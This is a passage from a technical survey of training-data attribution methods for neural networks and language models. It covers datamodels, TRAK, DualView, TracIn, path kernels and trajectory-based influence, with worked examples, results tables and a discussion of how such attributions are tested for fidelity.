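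For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and another 1.5 million on random tenths, because smaller subsets give different information. They trained about four million networks in all across two datasets. Each CIFAR-10 network on half the data took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so eight GPUs could train all 300,000 in about a week. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to explain 60,000 images, and they could use the same networks for all of them. But few people could afford to train a large language model 300,000 times.

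The datamodels predicted the outcome of training well. On new random halves, their predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, each averaged over 100 networks trained on the same half. When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images, the correlation was 0.96, although the datamodels had not been fitted to subsets like these.

They also used the datamodels to look for small sets of training images that a correct prediction depends on. For about half of 300 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images would cause a mistake. When they retrained without the chosen images, the network made a mistake on over 90% of the 300. The kernel surrogates of Engel and colleagues, by contrast, spread each prediction over thousands of small contributions, so a prediction can draw on thousands of examples and still fail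 when a few hundred are missing.

The weights of a linear datamodel depend on the size of the training subsets used to fit it. For the photograph that appears twice in the training set, suppose the margin is 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise. If the subsets are random halves of the training set, the best linear fit gives each copy a weight of 0.5. It correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the margin by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 0.5. If the subsets contain three quarters of the data, each weight falls to 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues found that the best subset size depended on the kind of removal they wanted to predict.

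Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points may behave differently on a query. A datamodel describes their average behavior, so it doesn't explain any particular network. This makes datamodels more useful for improving a dataset than for finding out why the network now in use rejected a loan application.

### Doing with fewer copies

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate similar scores from a handful of trained networks. They start by treating a network as linear in its parameters near their trained values:

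new output ≈ old output + g(x)·(change in parameters),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output for input x. Predicting a yes-or-no label with a linear function is logistic regression, so the network becomes a logistic regression with gradients in place of inputs. A random projection shortens the gradients, as in the kernel surrogates of Engel and colleagues.

For logistic regression, statisticians already had a good approximation to the leave-one-out effect, and TRAK builds on it. If φ is a projected gradient and A is the curvature matrix, the effect of example i is roughly

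φ(query)ᵀ A⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's correct label, so examples that it classifies correctly with confidence have little influence. The term hᵢ accounts for the curvature lost when we remove the example. In the earlier example of removing 6 from the values 1, 2 and 6, hᵢ is 1/3, and dividing the estimated shift of −1 by 1 − hᵢ = 2/3 gives the correct shift of −1.5.

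The shortcut depends on the linear approximation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) explains that this approximation is a good substitute for the network when the new parameters are close to the old ones. Retraining from a new random initialization may produce parameters far from the old ones, which is a good reason to use several trained networks instead of one.

On an image classifier and a language model, Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the results of training on subsets as well as datamodels did, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, which proposes a competing method, later compared TRAK with linear surrogates on five other tests. TRAK's scores ranged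 from 0.11 to 0.42 and were lower than those of the linear surrogates on every test.

### A kernel surrogate for groups of data

This method, KernelSM, is the previous section's kernel surrogate for whole training tasks or other groups of data. To predict a model's loss on a target task, it represents each selection of groups as a list of ones and zeros. It compares two selections with the kernel exp(−γd), where d is the number of groups on which they differ and γ sets how fast the similarity falls as d grows.

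Fitting this surrogate directly would still require training a model on every sampled selection. KernelSM avoids that by using the same linear approximation as TRAK, but around the model's starting parameters. It computes the starting model's outputs and gradients once. For each selection, it fits a regression to the shortened gradients of the chosen data and uses it to estimate what training would have produced. Each regression takes a few seconds and can run on a CPU.

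The first two columns of figures in the table give the error left after fitting each surrogate to the outcomes. The last column gives the error of the linear approximation as a share of the model's output.

| Setting | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.02% |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.40% |
| Examples in a prompt | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.51% |
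| Robot control tasks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.43% |

The kernel surrogate fitted better in every setting, by a factor of about two to four. The approximation was also accurate, though its error on modular arithmetic was above the 2% limit stated in the paper's abstract.

The linear datamodeling score improved less. It rose from 0.18 to 0.30 for modular addition, but the kernel surrogate's results there varied widely between runs. For robot control it rose from 0.76 to 0.80, an increase no larger than the variation between runs.

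The same work shows that such surrogates are unnecessary when the groups barely interact, because the weights of a linear surrogate then approximately equal influence functions, which require no retraining. In a simple two-class experiment, the results of leave-one-out retraining had a correlation of 0.98 with the linear surrogate and 0.97 with influence functions.

### Fitting a surrogate beside the network

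*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) returns to the last layer but replaces it with a support vector machine. It stores the network's final embeddings of the training examples and looks for weights that score each example's correct class at least 1 higher than every other class. The fitting keeps the weights small and penalises each example that falls short of this margin. The original network stays unchanged, and the support vector machine serves as its surrogate.

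As with representer points, the surrogate's output is a weighted sum of dot products between training and query embeddings, but many of the weights are exactly zero. Suppose one class has embeddings at −3 and −1 on a line and the other has embeddings at 1 and 4. The boundary lies at 0, halfway between −1 and 1, and would stay there if we deleted −3 and 4. Those two examples therefore get scores of zero. The setting for how strongly the method penalises shortfalls affects how many examples have non-zero scores.

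Fitting took 10 seconds for a handwritten-digit network and 42 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network on a CPU. Representer points took 30 and 65 seconds on a GPU. Once fitted, both methods took at most a few milliseconds per explanation, while influence functions took about 13 minutes even when Yolcu and colleagues restricted them to the last layer.

DualView also did better than representer points on most tests. For the CIFAR-10 network, DualView's top example belonged to the predicted class 87% of the time, compared with 61% for representer points. But when Yolcu and colleagues marked some training images so that the network would associate the mark with one class, DualView put a marked image first for 43% of the affected predictions, while representer points did so for 60%.

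None of these tests measures how often the support vector machine gives the same answer as the network. Yolcu and colleagues justify using it by citing theoretical results that, under certain conditions, gradient descent tends towards the widest margin between classes, as a support vector machine does. This makes agreement likely for many inputs but doesn't guarantee it for the one we want explained. Fitting a separate surrogate leaves the network intact, but we still have to check whether the two agree.

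The table compares the methods by what we have to train, which model the explanation describes, and what access it requires.

| Method | What we train | What the explanation describes | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Nothing | The original network's embeddings | Activations and training inputs |
| Influence functions | Nothing | Small changes to the original network | Parameters and labelled training data |
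| HD-Explain | Nothing | The original network's response to its inputs | Input gradients and labelled training data |
| RPS-LJE | Nothing beyond one small step in the last layer | The original network, approximately | Last layer, embeddings and labels |
| Representer points | The last layer, with a penalty | The refitted network | Last layer, embeddings and the network's outputs |
| Datamodels | Up to hundreds of thousands of networks, plus a linear model per query | The average result of the training procedure | Full training data and procedure |
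| TRAK | A handful of networks | The result of the training procedure, approximately | Training data, procedure and gradients |
| KernelSM | A regression per selection, plus a kernel model | How groups of data affect a target task | Starting model's outputs and gradients, and the grouped data |
| DualView | A support vector machine | The support vector machine | Embeddings and labels |
| Kernel surrogate of Engel and colleagues | A kernel model | The kernel model | Output gradients and labels |
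| LIME | A linear model per query | The linear model, near one input | The network's outputs only |

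## Must gradients be recorded during training?

Most of the methods described so far can work from the finished network and, in many cases, its training data. The exception is trajectory-based attribution, which scores examples by following their effect through the steps of training. Even this method doesn't require recording gradients during training, because we can recompute them later from saved checkpoints.

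We look back at training because an example may matter early and leave little trace in the finished network. Suppose the one-parameter squaring network, which outputs θx², starts with θ = 0. We train it on the example 2, whose label is 4, with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is (4θ − 4) × 4 = −16. Each training step multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. With a learning rate of 1/16, one step raises θ to 1, and the network now squares every number exactly.

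At θ = 1, the loss and its gradient are zero on all five training examples. An influence function or a dot product of loss gradients, computed from the finished network, therefore gives every example a score of zero, including the example 2, which produced the whole change. Real networks seldom fit their data perfectly, but an example's gradient tends to shrink as the network learns to predict it.

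### TracIn: adding up the steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes TracIn, which credits each training example with the fall in the query's loss during the steps that used it. If every step uses a single example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

Measuring each fall directly would mean choosing the query before training began, so TracIn estimates it from gradients. A small change Δ in the parameters changes the query's loss by about g(query)·Δ, where g(query) is the gradient of that loss. A step on example z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η·g(z). The step therefore lowers the query's loss by about

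η · g(z)·g(query).

Most training uses a batch of examples at each step, and each example then gets credit for its own part of the batch's average gradient. Few people save the parameters at every step, so the practical version of TracIn adds up the same quantity over k checkpoints:

score of z = η₁·g₁(z)·g₁(query) + … + η_k·g_k(z)·g_k(query),

where g₁ means a gradient at the first checkpoint and η₁ is the learning rate at that point. The derivation assumes that training uses each example once between one checkpoint and the next.

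Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 at two checkpoints, and the products of the gradients are 6 at the first and −2 at the second. The score is 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.4, so the example helped overall. From the last checkpoint alone, the score would be −0.2, and we would conclude that the example hurt.

Different checkpoints give different results in practice. Pruthi and colleagues changed a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a network on it, and then searched for the wrong labels by finding the examples with the most influence on their own loss. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint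 did.

Given that finding, TracIn's poor results in the earlier comparison with HD-Explain are weak evidence against the full method, because Sarvmaili and colleagues tested a version of TracIn that used only the last checkpoint and the last layer.

### How good is the estimate?

The formula approximates the query's loss as linear over each step. In the squaring example, the step reduces the loss on the query 1.5 from 2.53 to 0, but the formula gives a fall of 5.06, twice the true one. With a learning rate of 0.01, it gives 0.81, and the true fall is 0.75. On the digit network, for which Pruthi and colleagues chose low learning rates, the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

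Barez and colleagues point out that using only some checkpoints adds another error. Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the very beginning of training and the gradients are too small to add much once training has converged. The ideal version also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, calls this assumption unrealistic because such training would be far too slow.

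On CIFAR-10, TracIn placed more than 80% of the changed labels in the top fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points placed less than half there. As with RPS-LJE, finding wrong labels doesn't test whether the scores explain a prediction correctly.

Because the scores are dot products, examples with very large gradients can rank too high, a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also mentions. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues omitted misclassified training examples, which strongly affected many different queries, from some of the lists they displayed.

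TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. Two copies of the same photograph can both have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but TracIn gives a positive score to each copy that lowered the query's loss when training used it. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage, and it is one for finding which examples shaped the network, but it doesn't help predict what would happen without a particular record.

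### What has to be saved

With the checkpoint version of TracIn, we can compute the gradients after training, whenever someone asks for an explanation. We need the training data, the checkpoints and the learning rate at each one, though we may be able to do without the learning rates, since weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

If we expect many queries, it's better to compute the training gradients once and keep shortened copies. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, Pruthi and colleagues used three checkpoints and only the network's last layer, and reduced each gradient to 1,472 numbers. The full set would contain about 5.7 billion numbers. We can also join an example's gradients from all the checkpoints into one vector, which turns TracIn into a nearest-neighbour search like the ones used on embeddings.

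Recording gradients during training avoids computing them again later. The dattri-LLM software of Liu and colleagues can record them without changes to the training program. It captures the two pieces that make up each example's gradient in a layer as training computes them, and can save them to disk for later queries.

### Is a trained network a kernel machine?

Adding up gradient similarities over training can also explain the network's output instead of its loss. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, claims that every network trained by gradient descent approximately has the form

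output = a₁·K(x, x₁) + … + a_m·K(x, x_m) + b,

where x₁ to x_m are the training examples. K is the path kernel. At each moment of training, the tangent kernel gives the dot product of the output gradients for two inputs, and the path kernel adds up these dot products from the start of training to the end. The weight aᵢ reflects how strongly the loss on example i was pushing its output up or down, and b is the output of the untrained network.

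We can check this on the squaring network, where the tangent kernel between 1.5 and 2 is again 9. Before the step, the network's output for 2 was too low by 4, so with a learning rate of 1/16 the example's weight is 4/16 = ¼. The example contributes ¼ × 9 = 2.25 to the output at 1.5, which is the whole output.

If the claim held in general, it would settle which training examples a network uses and how much each one counts. Domingos argues that it gives us the exact space in which to compare a query with the training examples, so we would no longer have to choose a space ourselves.

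However, the weights depend on the query. Domingos defines aᵢ as an average over training in which moments count for more when the query and example i had similar gradients. Suppose the loss on an example pushed its output up with a strength of 4 early in training and 1 later. For one query, the tangent kernel with this example is 3 early and 1 later, so the example contributes 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13. For another query, the kernel is 1 early and 3 later, so the example contributes 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7. The path kernel is 4 for both queries, so the weight is 13/4 = 3.25 for the first and 7/4 = 1.75 for the second.

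An ordinary kernel machine has one fixed weight per training example. If the weights can change with every query, almost any function can be written in this form, so the form alone explains little. Domingos acknowledges that the weights and b depend on the query, but argues that the weights still play a similar role to those of an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They suggest skipping the average and reading the result directly as a sum over training examples and time.

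Read that way, the result is still a usable example-based explanation, because the contributions of 13 and 7 are correct whether or not we can split them into a kernel and a fixed weight. But Domingos's theorem is exact only as the learning rate approaches zero. Courtois and colleagues show that with ordinary step sizes, the error can grow with the sum of the squared learning rates.

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) remove both problems for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. They treat the logarithm of each class's probability as the network's output. Cross-entropy is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative is −1 for that class's output and 0 for the others throughout training. The weights are therefore the same for every query.

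Bell and colleagues handle steps of ordinary size by averaging the query's gradient along each step. Suppose a network outputs w² and a step moves w from 1 to 2. The output rises by 3, from 1 to 4, but the gradient at the start of the step is 2, which predicts a rise of only 2. The gradient grows steadily from 2 to 4 along the step, and its average gives the correct rise of 3. The training examples' gradients are still taken at the start of the step, because those gradients determined the step.

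The proof also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero. For losses such as squared error, they get a separate kernel machine for each training step, and it is not yet known when these can be merged into one.

Their kernel matched a small network on artificial data to within rounding error. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, a close match required saving the network at every training step and computing the query's gradient at 200 points along each step. A run of 1,000 steps would take 200,000 gradients for a single query. The match was poor with only one point per step, as in the earlier versions of the path kernel.

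An exact explanation can still involve many training examples. On the artificial data, examples near the boundary between two classes counted slightly more than others in their class, but Bell and colleagues concluded that the network mostly relied on combining a wide range of the data. Engel and colleagues saw a similar spread in their tangent-kernel surrogates, which use only the finished network.

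### Following a removed example through later steps

TracIn measures the effect of a training step when it happens, but later steps may undo or amplify that effect. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) had already proposed SGD-influence, which accounts for this, in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is training on small, randomly chosen batches.

Imagine two training runs with the same starting parameters and the same batches, except that the second run leaves out the gradient of example z. Just after the step that would have used z, the two sets of parameters differ by η·g(z) divided by the batch size. At the next step, the gradients of the two runs also differ, by about H times the difference in parameters, where H is the curvature of the loss on that batch. The step therefore multiplies the difference by

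I − ηH,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step does the same with its own learning rate and curvature. The dot product of the final difference with the query's gradient estimates how much the query's loss would change without z. If training uses z several times, we add up the effects.

With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the difference by 0.8, so only 11% of it is left after ten steps. TracIn would still count the example's original step in full. If the curvature is −2, each step multiplies the difference by 1.2, so it is about six times as large after ten steps.

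Unlike an influence function, this estimate doesn't assume that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. But it requires the parameters, the learning rate and a list of the examples in the batch for every step. For a network with about 11 million parameters, such as ResNet-18, saving 10,000 steps would take about 440 gigabytes at four bytes per number. We explain a query by starting from its gradient at the end of training and working backwards through the whole record.

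Hara and colleagues checked the method against actual retraining on training sets of 200 examples, and report that it identified influential examples accurately. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker for long training runs of deep networks, because the bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

Later researchers looked for ways to reduce the computation. Jiachen Wang and colleagues (2025) approximate the curvature from the gradients, so that one pass backwards through training gives every example an embedding that works for any query. Liu and colleagues describe SOURCE (2024) as another approximation of how an example's influence carries through later updates. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) present another method, MAGIC, as near-optimal.

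### When the formula assumes a different kind of training

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate such scores are and where the errors come from. To find an example's true effect, they left it out of one training step, continued with the same batches, and recorded the change in loss on other data. They tested the efficient version by Wang and colleagues, which they also call SGD-influence.

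The errors fall into three classes. Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match how people trained the network. Algorithm errors come from approximations, mainly from treating each step as a straight line. System errors come from rounding and from small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. System errors, which also occur in real retraining, were small.

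The largest configuration error comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula assumes plain SGD, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step size. A parameter whose gradient is always 0.01 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradient is always 10, while the formula assumes the second moves 1,000 times as far. Removing an example also changes both averages, which alters later steps.

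Deng and colleagues propose AdamW-influence, which tracks how removing an example affects the parameters and both averages. It takes about three times as much computation and working memory as SGD-influence. The table shows the Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects in networks trained with AdamW. The correlation is 1 if the estimates rank the examples correctly and about 0 if their ranking is unrelated to the true one.

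| Network and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
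| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence did better in every case, but its correlation was sometimes still too low to be of much use. The largest relative gain, for the convolutional network at 10⁻³, only raised the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090.

A reverse test showed that the gains come from matching the optimiser used in training. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with plain SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

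### Learning rate and length of training

Once the formula matched the optimiser, nearly all the remaining error came from estimating how the parameters would change. This was harder at higher learning rates, because a linear approximation is less accurate over longer steps. It was also harder for examples removed earlier in training, because the errors accumulated over more steps. For examples used in the last few steps, AdamW-influence ranked the effects almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the digit networks.

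In GPT-2, adding training steps lowered the correlation much more at a higher learning rate. Deng and colleagues trained the model for three epochs on either 512 or 1,024 blocks of text in batches of 32, which makes 48 or 96 steps. Doubling the number of steps cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵.

These runs are very short, and the largest model has about a billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how the method would do on the full training of a large language model. The high correlations at low learning rates also need some caution, because the effect of an example is easiest to predict when the network has barely learned anything. The best AdamW result, 0.948, came from the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. AdamW usually moves each parameter by about the learning rate or less at each step, so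 the 78 steps of that run can hardly have changed the network.

A lower learning rate didn't always help either. For the convolutional network trained with plain SGD, the correlation of SGD-influence was 0.808 at 10⁻³ and 0.616 at 10⁻⁶.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that indicates, without retraining, which scores have the largest errors. On the digit networks, its ranking of the errors correlated with the true ranking at 0.83 to 0.89. The formula could be as useful as a better score, because a reader could set aside the examples with the least reliable scores.

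### Choosing data with a shorter horizon

If errors accumulate over many steps, it may be better to look only a few steps ahead. Deng and colleagues tested this by using attribution to choose training data. The offline approach trains once, scores all examples over the whole run, and trains again on the best ones. The online approach scores a batch of candidates during training by their estimated effect K steps later, and keeps only the best for the next step.

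The best K depended on the learning rate. On handwritten digits, it was 5 at a rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error, which a lower learning rate reduces.

The next table gives perplexities for Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions and tested on questions in several languages. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added parameters.

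| Method | Full, keeping 50% | Full, keeping 80% | LoRA, keeping 50% | LoRA, keeping 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence did best in all four columns, though with full fine-tuning on 80% of the data its lead over the offline version was smaller than the margin of error. Deng and colleagues expect the offline version to remain competitive when training is short or the learning rate is low. Their comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size, so it doesn't show how much any method improves on random selection.

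### What we lose without a record

Embedding searches, influence functions, HD-Explain and representer points need no record of training. Nor do decision trees, LIME, transcoders or the tangent-kernel surrogates of Engel and colleagues. All of them give the same explanation for two identical networks, even if the two learned from their data in different ways.

Suppose we train the squaring network from θ = 0 on the example 2 and then on the example 1, with a learning rate of 1/16. The first step takes θ to 1 and the second changes nothing, so the example 2 accounts for the whole output of 2.25 at x = 1.5. If we reverse the order, the example 1 takes θ to 1/16 and the example 2 then takes it to 1, so the example 1 accounts for 0.14 of the output and the example 2 for 2.11. Both orders end with θ = 1, so we can't tell from the final θ how much each example contributed.

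This doesn't matter for an ordinary surrogate, because a decision tree or a LIME explanation describes what the network does with its inputs, and both training runs produced a network that does the same thing. It also matters little for an embedding search if the reader only wants training examples that the finished network represents similarly.

The lack of a training record matters when we want to know which data gave the network a certain behaviour. An influence function can miss an example that affected the network early in training. Datamodels and TRAK describe what the training procedure tends to produce, while saved checkpoints come from the training of the particular network that made the prediction. If the developer kept no checkpoints, retraining from a new random starting point would record a different network.

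## Do the retrieved examples account for the prediction?

Retrieved examples usually account for only part of a prediction, and a convincing one may account for none of it. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and we retrieve three training texts:

- "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon" resembles the query.
- "Warsaw, the Polish capital, lies on the Vistula" contains the answer.
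- A football report that keeps mentioning Warsaw and Poland never states the fact, but training on it may have done more than either sentence to make "Warsaw" likely after "Poland".

A text can resemble the query, contain the answer and change the network, but many texts do only one of these. Most fidelity tests check for only one of the three, so a method can pass one test and fail another.

### Removing examples and training again

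The most direct test compares attribution scores with leave-one-out effects. But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that leave-one-out effects are very sensitive to randomness in training and tend to miss the effects of groups of training examples.

Training is random because it starts from random parameters and usually processes the examples in a random order. Suppose a network's output for a query has a standard deviation of 0.5 across training runs on the same data, and removing one example lowers the output by 0.01 on average. We would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to measure this effect with a standard error half its size. If removing a group of 250 examples lowers the output by 1 on average, two runs with the group and two without it give the same relative precision.

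Removing groups also reveals effects that single removals hide, as with the photograph that appears twice in the training set. But the result doesn't show which members of the group mattered. It also needs to be compared with the effect of removing random groups of the same size, since losing any large part of the data can make a network worse.

The linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation that Park and colleagues used to test TRAK, checks many overlapping groups. We train networks on random subsets of the data, predict each network's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, and compare the predicted ranking with the actual one. Suppose examples A, B and C have attribution scores of 3, 1 and −1:

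| Training subset | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2.0 |
| A and C | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 |

The attribution scores rank the last subset correctly but swap the other two. The squared differences in rank are 1, 1 and 0, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(3 × 8) = 0.5. Multiplying every attribution score by 100 wouldn't change the correlation, so this test doesn't check whether the predicted effects have the right size.

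Random subsets also seldom leave out every training example that supports a prediction. If ten texts state a fact, a random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in 1,000 subsets. A method could therefore have a good linear datamodeling score without predicting what happens when all ten are removed.

### Tests that don't need retraining

If we know which training texts state the answer, we can count how many of them a method retrieves. This test is easy to run, but a text can state a fact that the network learned from other texts. A method can even pass without using the network. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so it would return the same texts for a trained network and a random one.

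Tail-patching does use the network. We take one short extra training step on the retrieved texts and measure how the probability of the query's answer changes. Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, used this test. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use a version that ignores the direction of the change:

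|new probability − old probability| / old probability.

The result is 50% whether the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 or falls from 0.02 to 0.01, so this version can't show whether the texts supported the answer or opposed it.

Berdoz and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia abstracts and tested sentences it generated. A gradient step on the top text retrieved by BM25 changed a sentence's probability by 159% on average. The change was 134% for their own method, DABGO, 4% for TrackStar and 2% for a random text. With the top 20 texts, the change was 77% for DABGO, 68% for BM25, 10% for TrackStar and 9% for random texts.

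These results favour DABGO for a reason that has little to do with the original training. DABGO trains one copy of the network to make the generated sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then picks the training texts whose loss differs most between the copies. This is nearly the reverse of the tail-patching test. For small training steps, training on text A changes the loss on text B about as much as training on B changes the loss on A, because both depend on the same dot product of gradients. The test also gives higher scores to texts with large gradients, which TrackStar's scores don't favour.

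To check the tail-patch results, Berdoz and colleagues retrained a model of literary texts without the top 20, 50 or 100 texts that each method chose for each of four generated sentences. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss more than removing the other methods' choices. This is better evidence of influence than the tail-patch results, but it covers only four sentences.

Tail-patching can also miss an example that has already influenced the model, such as the example 2 in the squaring network, because another training step on it would not change the model.

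### What influence functions estimate

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the estimates often describe a small adjustment to the finished network rather than the effect of retraining it. They named this adjustment the proximal Bregman response function.

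To find it for example z, we look for new parameters θ that minimise

D(θ) − (1/n) · loss on z + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the current parameters. D(θ) measures how far the network's predictions on the training data have moved from its current predictions. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last term corresponds to damping. The result shows how the network would change if it became worse at z while otherwise behaving much as it does now.

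This reply justifies the mathematics but not the usual interpretation of the scores. Even an accurate estimate of the proximal Bregman response function can't show what a hospital's model would have predicted if it had been trained without a patient's record.

### Training with and without the evidence

Neither side of that dispute shows whether the top-ranked examples have anything to do with the behaviour we want to explain. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this directly with pairs of language models that started from the same random parameters. They trained one model on a whole corpus and the other only on the sentences that lacked a certain property. If only the first model answers a query correctly, it probably learned the answer from the sentences with the property, so a good attribution method should retrieve them.

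Four of the properties were grammatical. Each query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. They searched a sample of five million training sentences for each property and compared three methods: plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

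The models used GPT-2 architectures and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives the results for models trained on 5.6 billion. The last three columns show how many of the top ten retrieved sentences had the property, for queries that only the full model got right.

| Query (correct / incorrect) | Full model's accuracy | Filtered model's accuracy | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
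|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four properties. Sindlinger and colleagues say gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method, but TrackStar did worse than it on the word order of questions.

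Filtering mattered less in some of the smaller models. With 68 million tokens of training text, it even raised accuracy on "himself" and similar pronouns from 58.1% to 61.7%, which suggests that the model trained on unfiltered text had barely learned the rule. For these pronouns, the influence methods retrieved a larger share of relevant sentences in models trained on less text. For the other properties, the amount of training text made only a modest difference.

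BM25 scored perfectly on the pronouns, but the test made this easy. The two sentences in a query differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues had also used word matching to decide which sentences had the property. BM25 matched the best influence method on the word order of questions and did worse than it on the other two properties.

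Most of the retrieved sentences without the property were still grammatically related to the query. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could provide partial support for the prediction on "The boy hurt himself". But such sentences weren't enough on their own, because the filtered model had also trained on them and still failed these queries. Nobody retrained the models without the related sentences to measure their effect.

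The retrieved sentences with the property also tended to match the query closely. In the largest model, 96% of those with a reflexive pronoun used the same pronoun as the query. Such sentences do little to show whether the model learned a general rule or only how to use a particular pronoun, such as "himself".

The results in the table may be better than a user would get in practice, because someone explaining an ordinary prediction often has no incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there are" and for questions, but much less well for the pronouns and for words like "anymore". But the filters made mistakes, so some apparent failures may be relevant sentences with the wrong label. A manual check found that the filter for question word order caught only 62% of the relevant sentences.

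### Facts and word matching

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence with both names from the filtered model's data. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared at least 30,000 times.

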